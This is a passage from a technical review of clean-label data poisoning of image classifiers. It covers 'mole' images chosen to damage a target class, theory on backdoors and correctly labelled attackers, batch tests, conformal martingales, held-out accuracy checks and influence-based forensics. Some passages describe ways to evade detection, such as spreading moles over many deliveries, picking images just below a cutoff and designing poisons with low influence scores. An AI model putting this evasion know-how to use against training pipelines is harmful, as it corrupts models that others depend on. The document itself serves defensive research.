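Wisdom and colleagues balanced the batches to rule out unequal class counts as the cause of the damage, and didn't present balance as a way to hide the attack. They estimated the most damaging number of moles for each pair as 276 cats, 135 birds, 189 trucks and 171 ships. To keep the combined batch balanced, they had to use one number for all four, and they chose 200. They suggest that allowing some imbalance could make the attack stronger. An attacker who keeps class counts normal may therefore do less damage, but probably not much less, since only 100 cats caused a loss of 51.6 points.

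### Backdoors that look like natural features

Because a look-alike image has genuine pixels and a genuine label, it is unclear whether any defence could work even in principle. The best-known argument for pessimism concerns backdoors. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data, a defender can't tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature.

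They support this with examples. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. A network trained on the result was more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat when they added a hat to it. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, so it isn't obvious that a filter should remove them. In another example, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as a tennis ball, just as a planted trigger would change the classification.

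This is an argument with demonstrations, and Khaddaj and colleagues don't prove it as a theorem. What they do prove needs an extra assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the network's average margin on images with the feature, when *k* of its training images have that feature too. If the assumption holds, and a simple linear formula predicts well enough how each training image affects the network, then the group of images that most strengthen one another is exactly the group with the trigger. Finding that group exactly is too slow, so they used an approximate search, after training 100,000 networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each attack. Against eight backdoor attacks, removing the suspects brought accuracy on triggered images up to 83–85%, from as little as 11%. Accuracy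 on normal images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

None of this covers moles directly. A backdoor attacker adds a trigger to pictures at test time, whereas a mole attacker leaves them unchanged and waits for the classifier to misclassify ordinary dogs. There is also no reason to expect "looks like a dog" to be the strongest feature among CIFAR-10's cats.

The offline mole attack uses images that were already in the clean training set, so a detector that looks only at which images the set contains must produce the same result with and without the attack. It might still flag these moles, but it would also flag them in a dataset that hadn't been attacked.

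Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a formal version of the pessimistic argument. They assume a defender who knows the distribution of clean data perfectly but knows nothing about the poison. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for any detector there is some combination of clean data and poison on which it does no better than chance. If the number is finite, the detector needs a minimum amount of data, which is impractically large for common image datasets.

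The theorem is about a detector that has to work against every possible attack. A defender who is looking for moles knows roughly what the poison is, and for that case Pichler and colleagues give a much more encouraging result. If the defender knows both distributions, clean or poisoned data are equally likely beforehand, and *N* is the number of examples, the lowest possible error rate is

½ − ½ · TV(clean, poisoned)

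TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of *N* examples. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. If a single cat image comes either from all cats or from the strongest 2%, the distance is 0.98, so the best detector is wrong only 1% of the time. With a hundred cat images from the same source, the error is practically zero. This assumes that the defender has the attacker's scorer, which is the hard part, but it shows that natural-looking poison can be detected in principle.

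### Attackers limited to correct labels

Another line of theory is closer to moles because it forbids wrong labels. In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017) study an attacker who gets a chance to replace each training example with probability *p*, but only with a correctly labelled one. They call such attacks "defensible" because the attacker can always claim that the examples came from the normal source. In a more limited version, *p*-resetting, the attacker can only keep an example or swap it for a fresh random one.

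Resetting sounds harmless, but it gives the attacker a way to steer. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to fail on one particular test picture. As each example arrives, the attacker estimates how likely that failure is if the example stays and the rest of the data are random. Examples that make failure less likely are more likely to be swapped. If μ is the chance of failure without an attack and ν is its variance over random training sets, this raises the chance of failure by at least

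pν / (1 + pμ)

apart from an error term that the attacker can make as small as desired. With free choice of replacements, the bottom of the fraction becomes 1 + pμ − p. For a learner with no randomness of its own, ν = μ(1 − μ). If the classifier would fail on the picture 10% of the time and the attacker controls a tenth of the data, both versions raise this to about 11%. With half the data, resetting raises it to 14% and free choice to 18%.

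These increases are modest because they are guaranteed against every learning method, and an attack on a specific method can achieve much larger ones. They also concern one chosen test picture, while moles damage a whole class. The result proves that correct labels alone don't make data safe, but it is almost no help in estimating how much damage a mole attack does. When *p* is 0.2%, the moles' share of CIFAR-10, the guaranteed increase is about 0.02 percentage points.

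Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, found a much larger effect for an attacker who sees the whole training set first. Replacing roughly √m of *m* examples with other correctly labelled ones can make a bad outcome almost certain. For 50,000 images √m is about 224, but the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so this isn't a usable estimate. The bad outcome can be anything that already had a small but not negligible chance of happening with random data, including a collapse in accuracy on dogs. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 hardly ever produces a classifier that misses half the dogs, so the theorem probably doesn't apply to that outcome. The theorem also doesn't show that picking images by off-class probability would find the right replacements.

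The 2017 paper also gives a guarantee that helps defenders. When the attacker can't choose which examples to replace, the untouched ones are still a random sample. Any rule that makes many mistakes will probably get some of that sample wrong, and adding correctly labelled poison can't change that. A learner that finds a rule fitting all the data therefore does about as well as if it had lost a fraction *p* of its examples. The guarantee can fail if the attacker sees each example before deciding whether to replace it. In the proof of this, the attacker removes every example of one particular input, so the learner can only guess its label.

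More recent papers reach similar conclusions. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, show that an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples can cause failures on many specific test cases, even for some methods that are optimal on normal data. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, measure average error instead. Their attacker sees the clean data, then adds any number of correctly labelled points. One learner that is close to optimal on clean data then has an error of 25%, but any learner that picks a rule fitting both the original and added data keeps nearly its usual guarantee. They prove this for two-class problems and leave the general multiclass case open.

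The mole results look surprising given these guarantees, since 0.2% of the data halved the classifier's accuracy on dogs. The explanation is probably that the guarantees apply to learners that fit all their data together, in any order. In the offline attack, the classifier takes two gradient steps on a batch in which every cat is a mole, and nothing makes it refit the 5,000 dogs it learned from before.

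## Can a whole batch be tested when no single image is suspicious?

Any one of the cat images in a mole attack on dogs could appear in clean data, but a random batch of cat images would almost never contain a hundred like it. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) describe a similar problem they call a subgroup shift, in which the new images all resemble some of the old ones but come in different proportions. They argue that outlier detection can't find the shift, since no single image is atypical, and that groups of images have to be compared instead.

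Nobody appears to have published a group test on moles. However, the published scores are detailed enough to estimate how one would perform, and researchers have measured how well the same tests work on other kinds of shift.

### Exchangeability and two-sample tests

A sequence of images is exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so is any shuffled dataset. Suppose a defender has 5,000 trusted cat images and receives 100 more. If both groups come from the same source, the pool of 5,100 is exchangeable, and any 100 images in it were equally likely to be the new batch.

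A batch's low probability doesn't expose an attack by itself, because every particular set of 100 cat images is equally improbable. The defender has to choose in advance a summary statistic that poisoned images would push to an extreme. A two-sample test computes this statistic from two groups of images and finds the p-value, which is how often chance would produce a value at least as extreme if both groups came from the same source.

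Off-class probability is the obvious quantity to summarise across the batch, since the attacker uses it to choose the images. The defender should also test each class separately, because the 100 moles in a class-balanced batch of 1,000 images are only a tenth of the batch but make up all of its cats. The defender can rely on this split because the labels are correct. Comparing each of ten classes with the other nine takes 90 tests.

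The reference cats should be ones that the scorer hasn't trained on, or honest new cats would look suspicious next to them.

### Counting the cats that look most like dogs

In the ResNet-18 scores discussed earlier, 1% of CIFAR-10's cats, or 50 images, score at least 0.99 as dogs. A random 100 cats should contain about one of them. The attacker's top 100 contain all 50. If each honest cat independently has a 1% chance of scoring that high, the probability of finding *k* or more in a batch of 100 is the tail of a binomial distribution:

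P(K ≥ k) = Σⱼ C(100, j) · 0.01ʲ · 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 100

C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* cats from 100. Since the defender runs 90 tests, one of them may look unusual by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value by 90.

| Cats out of 100 that score at least 0.99 as dogs | Probability by chance | After correction for 90 pairs |
|---|---|---|
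| 50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷² | 6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 0.0005 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1 (no evidence) |

The full attack is unmistakable, and ten such cats would still be clear evidence of poisoning. Six are just enough for significance at the usual 5% level. Four are useless as evidence, because an unpoisoned batch would have, on average, one or two pairs of classes with a count of four or more.

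The smaller counts could arise because the attacker diluted the moles with ordinary cats, or because the defender's scorer scores images differently from the attacker's. If only ten of the attacker's 100 moles fall in the top 1% by the defender's scorer, a filter with that cutoff misses 90 of them, but the count is still high enough to expose the batch. A batch test can therefore work with a much less accurate scorer than a filter needs.

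The test also works for pairs whose moles have low scores, such as trucks that look like cars. The count compares each truck with honest trucks, so 100 truck moles produce the same 50 hits and the same p-value as 100 cat moles. However, the test detects only that images were selected, not whether they are dangerous, so 100 birds chosen for looking like deer would also produce this result, even though those birds did not reduce accuracy on deer.

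### When the cutoff is unknown

An attacker who knows that the defender counts images in the top 1% can choose 100 cats from the 150 just below that cutoff, which reduces the count to zero. The defender can respond with a test that considers every cutoff at once.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is the standard choice. Let F(z) be the share of a group that scores no more than *z*. The test finds the largest gap between the two groups:

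Z = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_batch(z)|

For the attacker's top 100 out of 5,000, the gap is 0.98, because 98% of the reference cats score below all of the moles. With these group sizes and 90 tests, a gap of about 0.20 triggers an alarm. But the test is weak at the extreme end of the scores, where the moles are. Ten strong moles among 90 ordinary cats produce a gap of only about 0.1, so the test would miss a batch that the simple count catches easily.

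Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied a statistic that suits a small number of extreme cases better. They trace it to a story told by the statistician John Tukey, in which a young researcher is proud of 11 significant results at the 5% level, out of 250 tests. Chance alone would give 12.5. For a batch of *n* cats, the statistic compares the share that falls in the reference group's top α with the α expected by chance, and takes the most striking value of α:

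HC = max over α of √n · (share in the top α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

At α = 0.01, ten dog-like cat images out of 100 give a score of 9.0, and four give 3.0. Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more is notable at a single level. The threshold has to be higher when the defender searches over many levels and 90 pairs, and the defender could set it by simulation with unpoisoned cat images.

No method can detect poisoning that is too diluted. Earlier researchers had located the limit for a model in which the scores of clean images follow a bell curve and a few other scores have a higher average. Donoho and Jin proved that their statistic works whenever detection is possible under this model. If ten scores out of 10,000 are shifted, the shift must exceed about 2.1 standard deviations to be detectable. This figure is only a rough guide because the result is for very large samples. Softmax probabilities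 are also far from a bell curve, although *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the theory to other distributions.

A kernel test can compare whole lists of features instead of one score. It uses a similarity measure such as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is then

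MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the batch − 2 × average similarity between them

The defender shuffles the images between the two groups many times to see how large this number gets by chance. This takes only one test per class, so the defender has to correct for ten tests instead of 90. The disadvantage is that most features have nothing to do with whether a cat looks like a dog, and their random variation can hide the few that do.

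### Results on other shifts

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many of these tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using simulated shifts such as noise, rotation and missing classes. The best method overall ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of a classifier's ten output probabilities. It detected 47% of the shifts when given 100 new images and 70% when given 1,000. A defender against moles would do something close to this.

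The share of affected images also mattered. When a shift affected all the images, the method detected it 64% of the time from 100 images. When it affected only 10%, the rate was 25% from 100 images and 54% from 1,000. Moles make up 10% of a mole batch but all of its confounding class, so these figures favour testing that class on its own, even though it has far fewer images. But the figures are averages over very different shifts, so they don't predict a detection rate for moles. Rabanser and colleagues also say their approach isn't meant as a defence against worst-case attackers.

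Another option is to train a second network to tell old images from new ones. If it succeeds on images it hasn't seen, the two groups differ. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) tested this on a collection of 130,486 retinal photographs. With 1,000 training images and 100 test images, the network detected a shift in image quality 81% of the time and a shift towards patients with other illnesses every time. Detecting a shift in the patients' sex 79% of the time took 30,000 training images and 500 test images.

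A hundred mole images are too few to train such a network well. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method did badly with 100 images or fewer. A defender would have to pool several deliveries, and the classifier might already have trained on them by then.

General-purpose features can also miss a change within a class. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?*, a 2026 paper on the internal activity of image networks, compared activity on new images with a stored profile of the same class. Turkish roads differed clearly from a profile of Indian roads, but sleeping cats did not differ clearly from standing ones. Off-class probability is a safer basis for the test because the attacker has to select for it.

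Some poisoning research uses clean reference images to screen whole classes. *SCR* (2026) tries to reconstruct each training image's features from clean references, then looks for a consistent shift in what the reconstruction misses. On each of three datasets, it found over 99.5% of the poisoned images, averaged over twelve backdoor attacks, and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. Moles also shift in a consistent direction, towards the attacked class. But genuine cats may be easy to reconstruct from other genuine cats, leaving little shift to find.

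### Testing a continuous stream

A defender who tests every delivery runs many more than 90 tests. Keeping the total chance of a false alarm below 5% over a thousand deliveries would increase the number of dog-like cats needed to raise an alarm from six in a hundred to ten. The defender also has to decide where each batch ends, which is artificial if images arrive one at a time.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe a method that avoids both problems, called a conformal test martingale. Each new cat gets a p-value from its rank among the cats so far:

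pₙ = (cats with a higher dog score + θ × cats with the same score) / n

The counts include the new cat, and θ, a random number between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If the cats are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a large honest reference group, the attacker's top 100 cats all have p-values of about 0.02 or less.

The defender then gambles against the even spread. Starting with an imaginary capital of 1, the defender multiplies it after each cat by

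f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

Setting ε to −1 is a bet on small p-values, +1 is a bet on large ones, and 0 is no bet. Vovk and colleagues divide the capital equally between the three and redistribute 1% of it at each step. Since *f* averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, honest data offer no expected profit, whatever the strategy. A result called Ville's inequality then limits false alarms over the entire stream, however long it runs:

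P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To watch all 90 pairs with a total false-alarm risk of 5%, the defender needs c = 1,800. A mole with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money bet on small values by 1.49, so 22 moles in a row would raise the capital from 1 to 1,800. The defender could reach 1,800 with fewer moles by betting more heavily on p-values below 0.02.

Vovk and colleagues trained a model on white wines to predict their quality, then tested it on red ones. With a neural network and a threshold of 100, the median delay before the alarm was 55 wines. Measuring each wine's distance from its nearest training example cut the delay to 29.

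The capital shrinks during a long period without an attack, which makes a later attack slower to detect. A remedy called CUSUM compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value. It guarantees an average wait of at least *c* images before a false alarm, instead of limiting the chance of ever raising one. Another problem is that new images join the group used for ranking. In some of the wine tests, the red wines eventually counted as normal and the capital stopped growing. A patient attacker could exploit this by introducing moles slowly.

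### The Conformal Separability Test

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, use conformal p-values to compare a clean dataset with a suspect one. They train a network on each. Then, for a new image *x* and every possible label *y*, they compute how well the pair fits each dataset, keep the smaller of the two p-values, and take the largest result over all the labels:

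p∩(x) = max over y of min(p_clean(x, y), p_suspect(x, y))

If this number is at most a threshold ε, no label is plausible under both datasets, and the test flags the image. If the datasets are independent and each is exchangeable, the chance that the test flags an image is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% when ε is 0.05.

The paper's main theorem states that effective poisoning always makes the two datasets separable in this sense. The attacker has a trigger that changes an image and its label. The attack is effective on an image if, once the trigger is added, the clean data rule out the attacker's label and the poisoned data rule out every other label. No label is then plausible under both datasets, so the central step of the proof follows almost directly from this definition. The theorem is still useful because it assumes nothing about how the attacker designed the trigger.

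Esfandiari and colleagues tested small patches as triggers on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images. The table shows results for 500 triggered and 500 clean images that the networks had not trained on, with ε = 0.1.

| Dataset | Share of training data poisoned | Attack success | Triggered images missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 47.8% | 0.4% |
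| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.1% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

The test misses few images when the attack works well, as expected from the theorem. It also did fairly well against gradient matching, where the attacker leaves the target image unchanged. Across 100 pairs of clean and poisoned networks, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, and the test missed 9% of poisoned cases with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

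The theorem doesn't cover moles, which involve no trigger and no changed labels. Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't cover attacks that add items to a dataset to create false correlations. They also imagine a clean-label attack in which every item is normal but "the order and frequency are amiss", which describes moles well, and leave it for future work.

A defender could still run the algorithm on moles by comparing a network trained with the suspect batch to one trained without it. It would flag a dog that the first network confidently classifies as a cat and the second confidently classifies as a dog. But a mole attack first affects dogs near the boundary, where both networks may give substantial probability to both labels, so the test would probably miss many of them. It also requires a clean dataset, and Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how large that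 has to be.

### Missing references and honest drift

All of these tests need a trusted reference, which can be hard to find in continual learning. In the mole experiments, the confounding classes belonged to the current task, so the learner had no truck images from earlier tasks to compare the new ones with. The defender could use the other truck images that arrived for the same task, if the attacker didn't supply those too. Otherwise the defender would have to collect some independently.

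The reference doesn't have to be perfectly clean. Suppose 100 moles have already got into a group of 5,000 cats. The cutoff for the top 1% rises, so if the same batch of moles arrives again, about 25 of its images are above the cutoff instead of 50, which is still far more than chance would produce.

False alarms may be a bigger problem in practice. Rabanser and colleagues found that their tests flagged a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although both sets are supposed to come from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference had a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ but was harmless to the classifier, so a tiny p-value shows only that two groups differ.

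The binomial calculation also assumes that images arrive independently, but real images often don't. If someone uploads 20 photographs of one dog-like cat, the count goes up by 20. The defender could set the alarm level based on how often past clean deliveries contained six or more such images. The first photographs of a new truck that looks like a car would still raise an alarm, so a person would have to investigate before deleting anything.

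*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce needless alarms with a martingale that adapts to mild changes in the kinds of input that arrive, but still reacts if the relationship between inputs and labels changes. This could make it miss poisoning with correctly labelled look-alikes. A poisoned batch contains an unusual selection of cat images, but they all show cats, so the relationship between images and labels hasn't changed. A monitor that adapted perfectly would treat the attack as harmless drift.

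### Small or diluted batches

Even a small batch can raise an alarm if it contains only moles. Two cats that both fall in the top 1% have a p-value of 0.0001, or 0.009 after correction for 90 pairs. Mixing in ordinary cats quickly weakens the evidence. In a batch of ten cats, three would have to fall in the top 1% to raise an alarm.

An attacker could also spread the moles over many deliveries, with four strong ones in every hundred cats. Each delivery would pass the count on its own. But after 13 deliveries, the defender would have received 52 such cats out of 1,300, when chance predicts 13. The probability of getting that many by chance is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so pooling the deliveries or using a martingale would expose the attack. At two per hundred, twice the honest rate, the defender would need about 3,000 cats for a 90% chance of detection, and at one per hundred there would be no excess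 to detect.

It is unclear how much damage a diluted attack would do. In the offline experiments of Wisdom and colleagues, the damage usually peaked at a few hundred moles and then declined as the attacker added images with lower off-class probabilities. This suggests that ordinary cats protect the model as well as hiding the moles. But the researchers suspect, though they haven't tested it, that spreading the same moles over more training batches could do more harm, because the weights would have more steps in which to move. An experiment could keep the moles fixed and vary the number of ordinary cats that arrive with them, to see whether adding cats stops the attack from working before it stops the batch test from working.

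## Can held-out tests and influence tracing catch the attack by its damage?

A batch test can show that someone selected the images, but not whether training on them does harm. To find out, a defender can train a copy of the model on the batch and measure its performance on each class.

### Testing a trial copy

The defender saves the current model, trains a copy on the new batch, and tests both on trusted held-out images, which have reliable labels and which neither model has trained on. If the copy does about as well as the old model on every class, the defender puts it into service. If it does too much worse on any class, the defender rolls back, discarding the copy and keeping the old model.

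Nobody appears to have published a defence against moles that compares each class's accuracy before and after an update, but Wisdom and colleagues made that comparison in their mole experiments. Anyone who had done the same before accepting the update would have seen the 51.6-point loss on dogs and rejected it. The offline attack takes only two gradient steps, so trying the update and testing it takes little more computation than classifying 10,000 pictures twice.

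Total accuracy can hide the damage, so the defender has to check each class separately. A confusion matrix, which counts how many images of each class the model assigns to every other class, also hints at the cause. If the copy labels many more dogs as cats, the defender can start with the new cat images.

### How many held-out images the test needs

A measured accuracy is only an estimate. If a model's true accuracy on dogs is *p*, its accuracy on *n* test dogs has a standard error of

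√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy on 100 images, the standard error is 3 percentage points. Running both versions on the same images helps, because only images whose result changes affect the comparison. If *b* images go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the change in accuracy over *n* images is (c − b) / n.

Suppose an honest update changes the result for 10% of a class's images, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. With n held-out images in the class, the measured change in accuracy then has a standard deviation of √(0.1 / n) by chance alone. The table uses this assumption for a ten-class model, with the alarm threshold set so that at most one honest update in 20 triggers an alarm for any class.

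| Held-out images per class | Standard error of a single 90% accuracy | Measured drop that triggers the alarm | True drop caught nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 2.7 points | about 4 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 9 points | about 15 points |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 14 points | about 22 points |

Even with 50 images per class, the check would almost always catch the worst attacks, in which dogs lost 51.6 points, cars lost 50.4, and coats lost 29.3 to shirts. It would catch the milder attack, in which planes lost 11.5 points, about three times in four with 100 images per class and only about four times in ten with 50.

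The alarm has to be less sensitive when there are more classes, because each class adds another chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 classes of 50 images each, as in ImageNet's validation set, a class would have to lose 20 points to trigger it. A 50-point loss would still be obvious.

The 10% figure is a guess. A defender should replace it with one based on how much each class's accuracy changed in past updates, because training on clean images can also lower a class's accuracy, as when a continual learner forgets old classes. Training a second trial copy on a similar batch of trusted images gives a better comparison. If accuracy on dogs falls in both copies, the extra training probably caused the drop.

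Damage can also be spread too thinly to trigger an alarm for any one class. In the failed attack on deer, the other nine classes lost 14 points in total. Split equally, that is about 1.6 points each, which is too small a drop for the check to detect even with 1,000 images. Total accuracy is the better measure here, because it fell by a full point over 10,000 images and its standard deviation under the same assumptions is about 0.3 points.

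An attacker could instead spread the damage over many updates. Ten updates that each lower accuracy on dogs by 2 points would probably all pass, but together they would lower it by 20. The defender should compare each copy with an older version of the model as well as the latest one. In the continual-learning experiments, the replay method DER lost a median of 12.8% of its accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-100 classes, or roughly 8 to 9 points, over nine poisoned updates. Checking each update separately could easily have missed that loss.

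### Reject on Negative Impact

Rolling back discards the whole batch, including the 900 ordinary images in the offline attack. In continual learning, it could discard an entire new task. To keep the harmless images, the defender has to work out which images caused the damage.

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) tests training examples one at a time for the damage they do. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it in 2008 to protect a spam filter from an attacker who sends spam containing a whole dictionary, so that the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. For each new email, they drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random, trained the filter with and without the new email, and compared the number of validation mistakes. They averaged the difference over five draws and rejected any email that added too many mistakes.

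The test perfectly separated dictionary attack emails from ordinary spam. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. But the test failed against emails written to block one particular future message. The damage was confined to a message the defender hadn't yet received, so it might not show up in the validation set at all.

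Mole attacks damage a whole class, such as dogs, so any reasonable set of held-out dog images will show the damage. It is hard to trace to particular training images because it comes from many of them acting together.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, built an attack called StingRay that exploits this weakness. It starts from examples that already have the label the attacker wants and lie close to a chosen target, then alters each one slightly to resemble the target more. The attacker discards any poison that would do noticeable harm by itself. Suciu and colleagues delivered the poisons to the image classifier much as a mole attack would, updating a trained CIFAR-10 network with at most 64 of them in small batches.

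They also attacked three systems that don't use images, and tried RONI and a target-aware version of it as defences. The target-aware version assumes the defender already knows which example the model got wrong. It adds each suspect example to small random training sets and measures how often the resulting classifiers make that mistake. The last two columns show the share of successful attacks that each defence repaired.

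| Classifier | Average number of poisons | Attack success | RONI | Target-aware RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 16 | 70% | not run | not run |
| Android malware | 77 | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| Software exploits | 7 | 6% | 0% | 40% |
| Data breaches | 18 | 34% | timed out | 20% |

The 40% came with a large drop in the exploit predictor's performance, to 67% of its original level. The malware figures cover only the 97 attacks for which RONI finished running. Testing either version on images would have required training more than 50,000 networks for each threshold, so there is no direct evidence of how well RONI works against image poisons. The poisons also had altered features, unlike moles. But RONI failed because no single poison did enough damage to stand out, and that reason carries over to moles.

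The result of testing moles one at a time depends on what else is in the training set. If a defender adds one mole to thousands of ordinary cat and dog images, RONI will probably not flag it, since even adding all hundred moles to the clean training set did no visible harm.

Testing a mole within its own batch is more promising. The 100 cat moles caused 516 more mistakes on 1,000 test dogs, or about five each if they contributed equally. A defender could repeat the update without one mole and compare the results, but would have to keep everything else the same, including the order of the images. Otherwise, chance variation of about ten mistakes would hide an effect of five. With only 50 test dogs, the expected difference is a quarter of a mistake. Measuring the average loss on the dogs would help, because the loss changes with small movements towards the boundary, even if no dog crosses it.

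A simpler option is to test the images in groups. The defender replaces all 100 new cats with trusted, randomly chosen cats and repeats the trial. If accuracy on dogs recovers, the new cats were responsible. Doing this for all ten classes takes ten trials of two gradient steps each and doesn't require identifying individual moles. An attacker who supplies images for several classes could complicate the test by hiding moles in more than one.

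### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence estimation tries to predict what would happen if one example were missing, without retraining the model each time. For a training image *i* and a test image *t*, the standard formula is

influence(i, t) ≈ (1/n) · g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(i)

Here *n* is the number of training images and g(i) is the gradient of the loss on image *i*. *H* describes how the average loss curves around the final weights, and H⁻¹ corrects for that curvature. If g(i) and g(t) point the same way after this correction, training on *i* also lowered the loss on *t*.

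To explain a mistake, the defender labels *t* with the model's wrong prediction. If the model now classifies a dog as a cat, the formula ranks the training images by how much each one pushed the model toward "cat".

The derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point and a model that has reached it. Neural networks violate both assumptions. A method called TracIn avoids the curvature term by following the training itself:

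influence(i, t) ≈ Σ (η / b) · g(i) · g(t), summed over the steps that used image *i*

where η is the step size, *b* is the number of images in the batch, and the model at each step supplies the gradients. The earlier sketch of how one mole moves the boundary is a single term of this sum, for the last layer only.

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found that influence estimates often fail on poison. They trained networks on 10,000 pictures of frogs and planes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "plane". These zeros were the obvious reason the networks classified other zeros as planes, yet none of the standard methods consistently ranked them among the five most influential images. The networks had learned the 150 zeros so well that the loss on them, and therefore the gradients, were tiny.

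Their solution was to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. They call the resulting score GAS:

GAS(i, t) = Σ (η / b) · cos(angle between g(i) and g(t)), summed over saved versions of the model

This correction might be wrong for moles, which start out with large losses. Plain TracIn keeps the large effect that a car-like truck has on the gradient, and GAS removes it. GAS could then pick out the mole only if the mole's features were more like the misclassified car's than other trucks' features were. Plain TracIn might do better, but it also favours any image with a large loss, so only an experiment could show which method finds moles more reliably.

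Another of Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments used no poison, which makes it more relevant to moles. They took ordinary CIFAR-10 test images that a network sometimes misclassified, removed the training images with the most influence on each one, and retrained. The test images' error rates rose much more than when they removed training images at random. Influence scores can therefore find groups of unaltered images that affect a particular prediction, though the experiment covered only two classes at a time.

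### Tracing a failure back to its source

Hammoudeh and Lowd also used their scores to build a defence called FIT. It first looks for likely targets, which are test images whose predictions depend on an unusually large number of highly influential training images. It then removes the training images with the most influence on the most likely target, retrains the model, and repeats until the model no longer misclassifies that target.

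They tested the removal stage on a correctly labelled image poison with altered pixels. The attacker added 50 poisons to about 25,000 images, or 0.2% of the data, the same share as the moles in CIFAR-10. The defence removed 65.1% of the poisons and 0.02% of the clean images. Attack success on the chosen targets fell from 77.9% to zero, with no change in test accuracy. The procedure stops only once it has corrected the target, so the zero is less impressive than it looks, and the small number of clean images removed is the more useful finding.

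It also worked fairly well against an adaptive attacker who designed the poisons to have low GAS scores. For one pair of classes it found only 17.5% of the poisons, but removing those was still enough to correct the target's classification, so a defender doesn't need to catch every poison. Similarly, Dey and Islam found that with wrongly labelled poisons, catching more of them eventually stopped reducing the attack's success. After removing suspected poisons, the defender should therefore retrain the model and repeat the class-by-class test on it to judge whether the repair worked.

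Hammoudeh and Lowd expect FIT to fail when there are very few poisons, when poisons make up a large share of the data (they suggest 10%), or when they are no more influential than clean images. Moles make up 10% of their batch and all of its examples of the confounding class. Looking for unusual test images might not work either, because a successful attack may affect half the dog images. But the defender can skip that stage, because the class test has already found hundreds of misclassified dog images. Averaging the influence scores over these should give a steadier ranking than using any single image.

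Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, argue against scoring images individually, because poisons work as a group. On a simple backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, standard influence functions had precision (the share of flagged images that were poison) and recall (the share of poisons found) both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

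The method starts from one misclassified input and the full training set. It splits the training images into two clusters by how unlearning each image would change the model's last layer. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model to unlearn one cluster while retaining the rest. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, the method rules out the unlearned cluster as a cause. It keeps splitting the remaining images until it can rule out no more.

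| Attack | Dataset | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor patch, wrong labels | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 minutes |
| Bullseye polytope, correct labels | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 minutes |
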